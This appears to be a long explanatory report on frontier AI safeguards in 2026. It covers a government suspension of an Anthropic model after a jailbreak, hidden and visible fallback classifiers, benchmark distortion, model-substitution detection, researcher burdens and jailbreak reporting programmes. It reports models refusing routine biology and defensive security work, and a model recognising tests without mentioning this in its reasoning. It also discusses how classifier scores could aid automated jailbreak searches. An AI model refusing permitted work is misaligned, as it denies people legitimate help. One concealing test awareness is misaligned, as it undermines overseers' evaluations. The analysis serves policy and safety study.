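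CNAS proposed four axes a few days before Anthropic's announcement. Three roughly match Anthropic's: how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the results are and how many people can obtain it. The fourth, depth, measures whether the jailbreak lasts for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task by an AI agent. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for this, although a jailbreak that fails after two exchanges is much less useful for most serious attacks. CNAS also proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models, which would give the government its own assessment of capability gain.

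The Frontier Model Forum's November proposal is also modelled on CVSS. Ferreira says it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are very close to Anthropic's, but it isn't clear whether the forum's scale formally replaces the July draft. A scale shared by several companies would make their ratings easier to compare, though it wouldn't satisfy critics who want someone outside the industry to rate jailbreaks.

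### What the suspension changed for providers

Security experts warned in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that companies afraid of punishment might remove abilities that defenders rely on. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge similarly predicted that providers will err on the side of caution, because annoyed users are less of a threat to a company than a government that can shut it down.

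The new classifier fits this prediction. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was minor, yet it accepted more false positives to block it and restore access to the model. Anthropic later opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave likewise attribute more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk. They note that the company had no equivalent programme for chemical and biological weapons.

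Lost sales alone might not be enough to make a provider so cautious. Eighteen days is about 5% of a year, so a wider safety margin that cost 1% of a model's annual revenue would pay for itself only if it lowered the yearly chance of such a suspension by about 20 percentage points. But no company can know in advance that a suspension will be short. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that the government's ability to turn off its models threatened those plans.

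Fear of the government explains only part of what Anthropic did. The company had doubled the staff working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch and had already set an unusually wide safety margin. After the suspension it loosened some of its restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, so pressure from customers evidently still mattered.

Some evidence suggests that the case affected other companies. The law firm Steptoe reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations approved by the White House. OpenAI said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had ways to limit the spread of their models, so officials apparently expected the case to influence future releases.

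The suspension is a poor basis for predicting what will happen after the next serious jailbreak. Anthropic had already fallen out with the administration over military uses of its models, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had worked for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". A company on better terms with the White House might have received more time, or a private request for a fix. Fable 5 was also unusually capable, and the executive order was only days old. With a single case, nobody can separate the effects of these circumstances from the effect of the jailbreak.

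The case is also weak evidence about automated jailbreak discovery. Moussouris describes a simple change of wording followed by manual work, and no public account mentions an automated search. A provider that had made such searches much harder could still have faced the same order.

Five months later, Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which he said no incident had prompted. The June suspension may have made Anthropic more willing to wait, but the announcement came amid wider concern about the power of unreleased models, so the pause can't be attributed to the suspension alone. The pause applies to new models, so Fable 5.2, released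 three weeks earlier, remains available to the public.

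## What users and independent evaluators can no longer see

When a classifier flagged a request for help with developing frontier AI models, the most capable systems, Anthropic deliberately weakened Fable 5's answer and didn't tell the user. By contrast, users saw a notice that Opus 4.8 had taken over if their question was flagged for biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic agreed to change the hidden safeguard the day before the government had Fable 5 taken offline.

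### The hidden safeguard and its reversal

Anthropic itself disclosed the Fable 5 safeguard on page 13 of a 319-page safety document, specifying that no other model would take over. The company planned to rewrite the user's prompt, adjust the model's activations or make small changes to its weights. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserved the original. Press accounts disagree about how the safeguard worked. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that researchers had found Fable 5 quietly sending requests to a lesser model.

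Critics also disagreed with Anthropic about who would be affected. A former employee, Behnam Neyshabur, suggested that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. Anthropic gave a much narrower description, which listed building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

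A few customers could have been affected far more often than that average. If 0.1% of organisations accounted for all the affected traffic and each sent an average number of requests, about 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer. If they each sent 100 times the average, the share would be 0.3%. Nobody outside Anthropic could check either figure, because users couldn't tell which answers it had weakened.

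Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguards in a statement to developers on June 11, reposted by frb1 in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. It said that visible safeguards take longer to build because they must withstand probing by attackers. Hidden ones can target requests more narrowly, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Users would now see when a flagged request was sent to Opus 4.8, but there would be more false positives while Anthropic improved the classifiers.

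An automated search gets much less information if it can't detect when a classifier has flagged it. But honest users can't appeal against a decision they don't know about, and they may build on a weakened answer. thezvi argued that people would suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd, even when the request hadn't been affected. He thought this would be far worse than an open restriction that applied ten times as often.

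Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* gives an example of why it is useful for users to see when a model is switched. Its author asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and saw the model switch to Opus. Within days the same question got a normal answer. A user who got a slightly worse explanation without notice would have had nothing to report.

Much of the backlash was about secrecy. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the loss of access "under the table". *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, even frustrating ones.

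Others objected to the restriction itself, which the reversal left in place. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other developers whose models pose similar risks but have weaker safeguards. Both can be true, and users can't tell from a notice on each flagged request whether the rule mainly serves safety or Anthropic's market position.

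### Testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5

Visible fallback created a different problem for organisations that test models' capabilities. In June, several reported that they could not fully test Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 kept answering in its place or the API returned a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), in the newsletter The Batch, collected their results. Other results come from Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested the model before launch, and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

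| Benchmark | What it tests | Share refused or answered by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | Rebuilding a program from its compiled form | 100% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% of tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Coding tasks at a command line | 20.9% of trials |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very difficult academic questions | 9% of tasks |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 9% of questions |
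| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |

ProgramBench is an ordinary engineering test that involves working out what a compiled program does. This is also a hacking skill, and Anthropic's cyber classifiers block it. Anthropic therefore published a ProgramBench score for Mythos 5, which has no such classifiers, but not for Fable 5.

Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, found that the API refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity, so it ran its tests with Opus 4.8 as a fallback (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

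These rates are much higher than the figure Anthropic gave at launch, under 5% of sessions, but both can be right because most customers don't mainly ask hard science questions. The benchmarks are a poor guide to how often an average user meets a fallback, but a better guide for a scientist.

### How fallback distorts a score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and the classifiers flag 20 of them. The stronger model would solve 90% of any group of tasks, and the fallback model 70%. The tester can report at least three scores:

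- 86%, if the fallback model's answers count (72 tasks solved by the stronger model and 14 by the weaker one)
- 72%, if every flagged task counts as a failure
- 90%, if the tester leaves the flagged tasks out.

A competitor that solves 80% of the tasks falls below the first score and above the second. The first score is the best guide for customers who have fallback turned on, and the second for those who have it turned off. The third is closest to the stronger model's own ability, but only if the flagged tasks are as hard as the rest. If they are harder, leaving them out overstates that ability.

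In Vals AI's test on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with Opus's help and came second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and came 94th. Opus had therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of its tasks involved restricted subjects.

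Agents often switch models partway through a task, which is harder to account for. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. If Opus had replaced Fable 5 on a random 20.9% of trials, Fable 5 should have scored about 86.9%, but it scored 84.3%. With 445 trials, the difference could be chance. It could also mean that Opus does worse when it continues another model's work, or that the flagged tasks were those where the stronger model helps most.

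Agents' Last Exam separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those that Opus took over. Fable's pass rate was 22.8% on the first group, 17.6% on the second, and 22.0% overall. These numbers don't quite fit a fallback rate of 35%, since the two groups average to 22.0% only if Opus took over about 15% of the tasks. The evaluators may have counted refusals and completed fallbacks differently.

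### How testers report it now

By September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave both scores that included the fallback models' help and scores that counted every assisted task as a failure. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, these were 85.02% and 79.03% respectively. Fallback affected 23 of 267 tasks (8.6%), well below Anthropic's figure of 20.9% for Fable 5. The two tests used different set-ups, but the drop is consistent with Anthropic's claim that it had made the classifiers interrupt less often.

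SRE Bench, named after the work of keeping online services running, shows how much a score can still depend on how it is calculated. Fallback models helped with 195 of its 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% (about 60 tasks) with their help and 10.69% (28 tasks) without it. On the 67 tasks that Fable 5.1 handled alone, it solved those same 28, or about 42%. All three figures are correct, but a reader's impression of the model would depend heavily on which one they saw.

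Inspect, UK AISI's testing tool, now records which model produced each response and counts the fallbacks in each task, according to *Fallbacks*, part of its documentation. If a tester hasn't set up fallback, a refusal normally scores zero, the same as a real failure, so Inspect also has an option to report refusals as errors.

When a model declines a request, Anthropic's API reports the category that caused the refusal, unless a fallback model answers instead. Testers can therefore count the switches to a fallback model but can't tell how many were caused by biology and how many by cybersecurity. Withholding the category has no obvious security benefit, since an attacker can get it by turning fallback off.

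Refusals can also come partway through a task. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on most of its biology benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median such case, the model had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. LatchBio recommends using a fallback model to avoid losing this work, but the result then reflects the work of both models.

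A score also goes out of date when a provider changes its classifiers. After Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the new cyber classifier, Mercor, a company that builds tests for AI models, ran its coding benchmark again. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the score on tasks about diagnosing faults from the records that running software produces fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on tasks about connecting software systems fell by two points, and the score on a separate test of office work was flat. Anthropic hadn't said how much more harmless debugging the classifier would flag. Mercor's result suggests that the effect was large for at least one kind of debugging, though it comes from a single benchmark.

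Anthropic's safeguards kept outsiders from directly measuring Fable 5's capabilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where they had only Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5. In subjects the classifiers don't cover, testers could measure Fable 5 as well as any other model, so The Batch went too far in concluding that the safeguards had made direct measurement impossible.

### Why some testers withheld their questions

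Some organisations chose not to run their tests because Anthropic would have kept the questions for 30 days. In June, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning with private puzzles, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5. If private questions leak into training data, later models can score well using memorised answers, which makes the test useless for everyone.

ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every provider it tests. Anthropic had promised not to train on the stored data, so the risk was probably small, but an exception for one company would have been hard to defend to the others. The foundation said it would publish results if it could test without handing over the questions.

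The retention requirement delayed ARC's verified testing of Fable more than it limited what the public knew about Anthropic's models in general. Opus 5 came out in July without the requirement, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported verified scores on launch day. Some ARC result for Fable 5 must also have existed by then, because The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the models on ARC Prize's newest test.

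### Can customers detect a different model?

Labels and logs help only if the provider reports the switch correctly. Researchers have studied whether customers can detect a switch themselves, with mixed results.

*Model Equality Testing* (Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, ICLR 2025) compared answers from 31 services hosting Meta's open Llama models with answers from Meta's original weights. Using about ten samples per prompt, it found a measurable difference at 11 of the services. These differences are not necessarily evidence of cheating, since a company may have compressed the model to save money or configured it differently.

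Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests using only the text of the answers were poor at detecting compressed versions of the same model and substitutes that handled only some of the requests. The model's probabilities for each token gave stronger evidence, but many providers don't release them.

Substitution is harder to detect when the provider uses the substitute model for only some requests, because the average score changes less. Suppose the advertised model answers 90% of test questions correctly, a substitute answers 70%, and the customer knows what score to expect. If the provider always uses the substitute, the customer needs about 20 questions for an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the substitute answers one request in ten, the average falls only to 88%, and the customer needs about 1,500 questions. At Anthropic's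 figure of 0.03% of requests, the customer would need more than 100 million.

A tester who knew which subject to ask about could do far better, because most of the questions would then get the weaker answers. But without Anthropic's own disclosure, few people would have known which subject to test. Customers of closed models also lack a copy of the original model to compare with, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin had. They can notice that a model has changed since last week, but they can't easily tell whether it was the advertised model to begin with.

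### Scores, thresholds and raw reasoning

Even when fallback is visible, providers withhold details of how their safeguards reach a decision. The refusal details that the UK institute documents for Fable omit the classifier's confidence score and blocking threshold.

Withholding scores is the best-justified kind of secrecy, because an automated search could use scores of 0.99 and 0.60 for two blocked prompts to choose which one to build on. The institute's own search worked without scores, but having them would probably have made it even cheaper.

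Anthropic also hides Fable's raw reasoning, the text the model writes while working on a problem, and blocks attempts to extract it, with no fallback. The main reason is that competitors could train their own models on this text. Developers can still turn on an official summary of the reasoning, or ask for a short explanation and the evidence behind an answer. But Anthropic warns that an instruction to give the reasoning verbatim or in full can cause a refusal, even if the instruction is in a tool description that the user never sees.

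Evaluators lose more than ordinary users do when they can see only a summary of a model's reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often recognised when it was being tested or graded, and did not always mention this in its reasoning. During training, its reasoning in one card puzzle gradually became incomprehensible. An outsider who sees only a summary can't properly check how often the model recognises tests, and might never notice that its reasoning has become incomprehensible. Releasing all the reasoning to everyone would make the model easy to copy, so it seems better to give selected evaluators access under a confidentiality agreement, as long as they may publish their conclusions.

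### Which facts are safe to publish

Secrecy can make an attack harder, but it also means that users and regulators have to take the provider's word for how well its safeguards work, as they did when Anthropic announced that its newer classifiers interrupted people less often.

Notifying users that the model has changed carries some risk, since it confirms to an attacker that the request was flagged. Anthropic was right that its hidden safeguard gave attackers less to work with. But an attacker can usually tell anyway when a provider refuses a request or sends it to a clearly weaker model, so the notice gives them little new information. Naming the replacement model gives them even less, and the name is very useful to honest users and testers.

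Average figures are safer to publish than details of individual decisions. A provider could report, for each subject, the share of harmless requests it flags and the share of harmful test requests it misses, before and after each major change. Neither number helps an attacker choose the next prompt. If the provider also published a version number and date for each classifier, testers would know when their scores had gone out of date. An attacker would learn mainly that an old jailbreak might have stopped working, which they would find out anyway by trying it.

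Publishing some averages could show attackers which subject is poorly defended, but a short delay while the provider fixes the problem would avoid most of that risk. The exact threshold, the score for each request and examples of harmful prompts that got through are much more useful to an attacker. Providers have good reason to share those only with testers they trust, such as the UK institute, and to let those testers publish their conclusions.

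## What the defences cost safety and security researchers

Anthropic's help page still recommends against using its Fable models for professional biology research and drug development, months after the company made its biology classifier more precise. This is the best-documented burden on researchers, because Anthropic, which built the safeguards, acknowledges it. The evidence for other burdens consists of many complaints and a few counts of refused requests, but nobody appears to have counted the projects that researchers delayed or abandoned.

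### Blocked work in biology

Journalists who tried Fable 5 at its launch in June 2026 found that it passed the question "What are mitochondria" to Opus 4.8. The news site Silicon Canals also reports that a researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling kept setting off the classifier in Claude Code, even when the only message was "Hello". The researcher's project files may have caused the flags, since the classifiers check those too.

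Anthropic had blocked nearly all biology on purpose, because useful and dangerous work can look the same. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whose developers isolated toxic parts of snake venom.

The problem extends beyond Fable. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who described his "daily experience" of using frontier AI for bioengineering in May 2026 as "one of frustration". The benchmark has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional ones that conceal a biosecurity hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks about as often as hazardous ones, or more often. Filters in the providers' APIs, which act before the model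 has reasoned about the task, were the most common cause of refusals. The disguised hazards made this a hard test for the models, but the results suggest that many of the refusals added little safety.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set kept the task the same and varied only the risk, by changing the target from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from a more tightly controlled organism. Each model received every request five times. The share refused ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, depending on the model. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models, but because the test included only four of them, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 78.

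A model that refuses often isn't necessarily good at recognising risk. The researchers measured this ability with a statistic called Youden's *J*, which here is roughly

*J* = (share of high-risk requests refused) − (share of harmless requests refused).

A model that refuses 95% of requests regardless of their risk scores zero on *J*. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, 0.787, but ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at refusing high-risk requests. A high *J* doesn't show that the refusals prevented harm, since one of the high-risk requests is for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards an antidote.

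Refusals are more disruptive when an AI agent runs a long series of steps, because one refusal can stop the whole run. If each of 20 steps has a 5% chance of refusal and no fallback model takes over, only about 36% of runs will finish.

The defences also affect some biologists more than others. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that overly cautious models mostly refused questions closely related to dangerous knowledge, rather than questions about harmless biology in general. Fable 5 at launch was clearly an exception. On most models, though, someone studying dangerous pathogens to treat the diseases they cause will probably meet far more refusals than a botanist.

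Some of these researchers can use another model. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes getting little help from one model and then designing parts of a vaccine with the Chinese model DeepSeek. If the account is accurate, the safeguard delayed this researcher's work but did not prevent it. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) argues, by contrast, that scientists have no adequate substitute for the leading models. Both can be right, because a weaker model may be good enough to design part of a vaccine but not to run a long research project. Where no other model is good enough, a safeguard does more to hinder both researchers and anyone who wants the same help to make a weapon.

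### Blocked work in security and AI research

*Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reports that Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM X-Force, complained in June that Fable 5 rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", including reading a blog post. Anthropic classes news and high-level descriptions of cyber activity as benign, so a block on an ordinary blog post would be a false positive. Anthropic intended other blocks, since its list of high-risk work that Fable 5 should refuse includes red teaming and bug bounties, which are many security researchers' jobs. It has since let Fable look for software vulnerabilities, so the June complaints partly describe a stricter product than the current one.

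The best count of refused defensive work comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,390 prompts from a US student competition where teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the prompts were for legitimate defence, and the three models studied refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests to make systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but none of the requests to read logs. These figures include vague answers as well as outright refusals, and the models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models refuse.

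Defenders who said they had permission were refused more often, 21.8% of the time compared with 11.6% for everyone else. Cisco Talos found nearly the opposite in criminals' logs, where a claim of permission usually worked. The models were different, and honest users may mention permission mainly when they are asking for something sensitive. When Campbell and colleagues reworded refused prompts to leave out the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, though simply asking again might also have lowered it somewhat. They also report a 50% refusal rate for prompts that contained both a claim of permission and a word such as "exploit", but this is much weaker evidence because their other rates imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

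Still, it would be bad if claiming permission helped people who lie about it and hurt those who tell the truth.

Moussouris compares the restrictions on AI models with earlier rules that hurt defenders. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so web browsers shipped with weak encryption that attackers could break. She later helped renegotiate export controls on intrusion software whose first version would have required a licence to share urgent information during an attack. These examples show well-meant rules backfiring, but a company can change a classifier much faster than governments can change a treaty. For example, Anthropic loosened its cyber restrictions within about two months of Fable 5's return.

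There is more evidence that AI researchers were angry than that they lost work. Dean Ball called Fable 5's hidden limits on frontier AI development "secret sabotage", according to Silicon Canals. Anthropic soon made the limits visible. There is no public count of safety researchers separate from people building competing models, and much of the two groups' work involves the same code.

### The risk of testing a model

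Researchers who test safeguards also risk losing their accounts. If someone sends a model 200 harmful requests to see how many it will answer, a classifier that catches 95% of them will flag the account 190 times. These requests look just like an attacker's to a monitoring system, and the major providers' usage policies forbid both.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that to their knowledge OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but described one case in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also reported suspensions in 2026. These reports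 don't show how common suspensions are, but a few well-known cases may be enough to deter other researchers.

The 2024 proposal asked companies for a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue people for good-faith research, including under US laws against unauthorised computer access and bypassing copy protection. Under the technical one, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any that it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and avoid other people's data. The company could not be the sole judge of whether someone had acted in good faith.

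It is hard to tell researchers from attackers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse of the access they grant. Alternatively, an independent appeals process could review suspensions afterwards.

They argued that a safe harbour wouldn't help malicious users, because anyone who broke the rules would lose its protection. This is convincing for protection from lawsuits but less so for protection from account bans. If a company discovers too late that someone protected as a researcher wanted weapons instructions, it can close the account but not take back the answers. An account exempt from bans is also very useful for an automated search, as it was for the UK AI Security Institute's. Such protection therefore seems reasonable for vetted testers but too risky for anyone who merely claims to be one.

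Providers have granted only part of what the proposal asked for. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic safety research, though the exact scope remained unclear. At the time, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours for traditional security research but kept the right to decide who was acting in good faith. More than two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that these protections may still not cover jailbreaks, because companies' security programmes often exclude them.

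Access without the usual filters has also been slow to arrive. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was setting up a way for approved biologists to use Mythos 5. In September it said it still expected to open enrolment for scientists "soon". Its Life Sciences Verification Program now admits verified organisations. Small laboratories and independent testers have far fewer options than large corporations and government institutes. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, published in November, states that access to unfiltered models remains limited to large corporations, which is too strong as a general claim because government institutes have such access too.

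### Who accepts a report of a jailbreak

A researcher who finds a jailbreak may have nowhere to report it. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that some companies would rather not have a written record of a danger, because it could help someone sue them for negligence. They note that OpenAI at first supported a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. This shows that companies worry about liability, but not that any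 of them ignored a report because of it.

Even where researchers can report jailbreaks through an official programme, the terms can be strict. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and both require an application and a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. It is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

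The company that receives a report decides how serious the problem is, usually by rules the researcher can't see. It has a reason to choose a low rating, since developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has contacts at most of the large developers, but those developers still dispute its severity ratings and set their own timetables for fixes. He and Barton-Cooper find jailbreaks themselves, so they would benefit from better terms. But they quote the companies' own terms, so that part of their case doesn't depend on anyone's account of a dispute.

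Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks, which it opened after the government restricted Fable 5, shows that other terms are possible.

| | Weapons-related jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Required | None |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Allowed once the researcher and Anthropic agree on timing |
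| Warning other companies | Unclear | Allowed |
| Grading | Rules not shown to participants | Published draft severity scale |
| Payment | Bounty | None |

The subject matter may also explain some of the difference, besides the outside pressure that Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to. Companies can often repair a software flaw once someone reveals it, but nobody can take back leaked instructions for a weapon, so a leaked jailbreak could do more lasting damage in biology than in most cyber cases. That is a good reason to keep prompts and answers secret, but a much weaker reason to stop someone from saying, after the fix, that a jailbreak existed.

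Anthropic's most open programme pays nothing, although the company has written that someone who finds a jailbreak may sell it on the black market if legitimate channels do not pay well.

### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting options inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found a "thumbs-down" button that gives no acknowledgement and a form for reporting unlawful content, with no promise of action. Neither lets a researcher explain how a jailbreak works.

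They also dispute that fixes take so long, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable 5 case supports them, since within three weeks Anthropic had a classifier for the technique Amazon reported. But that classifier also flagged harmless debugging more often, so Google may be right that a *good* fix takes a long time. Google could still accept reports while it works on a fix, because a company can't start to fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about.

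### Proposals for a better system

Some of the remedies that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose need only a change of terms. Non-disclosure agreements could cover the working prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their findings broadly after a fix or a set period. The agreements could also allow reports to governments and other affected companies. Developers could publish their grading rules, let an independent expert hear appeals, and accept reports all year instead of in short contests on a single subject.

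For the longer term, the two propose a clearing house modelled on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has received reports of software flaws since 1988. It would check who is reporting, grade the jailbreak by a shared standard, warn all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix it. After that, the researcher could publish and collect a reward. The clearing house would also publish figures that outsiders can't see at present, on how many jailbreaks people report and how long each company takes to fix them.

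A shared reporting system would save researchers much repeated work. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, whose forms range from seven fields to 53. Nine of the systems allow public disclosure, eight coordinate with other organisations and only three let people report anonymously. These counts overstate the options for reporting jailbreaks, because they include incident databases and programmes for ordinary security flaws.

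The same team released a free tool, also called FLARE-AI, on July 1, 2026. A researcher describes a flaw once, in as few as six required fields, and chooses which developers, security bodies and databases should get the report. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. At launch the tool was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations, and developers do not have to act on the reports they receive. The tool links to CERT/CC's reporting system, where, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts can review a report, coordinate disclosure with the affected companies and give the flaw an official identification number.

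A government clearing house is another option. CNAS proposed in June that CAISI and the National Security Agency should receive jailbreak reports and authorise their publication. The same month, Axios reported that the US government was setting up a clearing house for vulnerabilities under its new executive order on AI security, though one built for software flaws might not accept jailbreaks.

Providers have some good reasons to be wary of these plans. A clearing house would hold working jailbreaks for several companies' models, which would make it a valuable target for thieves. Publication deadlines also work less well than for software. One jailbreak may affect many models, and a developer can't update copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so some models will still be vulnerable when the details come out. Vetting the people who report jailbreaks takes staff and time,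 and a hurried check could admit the wrong person. After June 2026, companies may also fear that a report shared with the government will lead to an order to withdraw a model.

Most of these concerns are about releasing working prompts to the public, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't propose. They apply less strongly to publishing grading rules, acknowledging reports or letting a researcher warn a second company in confidence.

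By early December 2026, companies had made the most visible progress on grading, with the Frontier Model Forum proposing its own scale after Anthropic's draft. The forum had already arranged an agreement that lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks, but in August Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking the forum to publish how much members use the agreement. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic has narrowed its non-disclosure terms since then.
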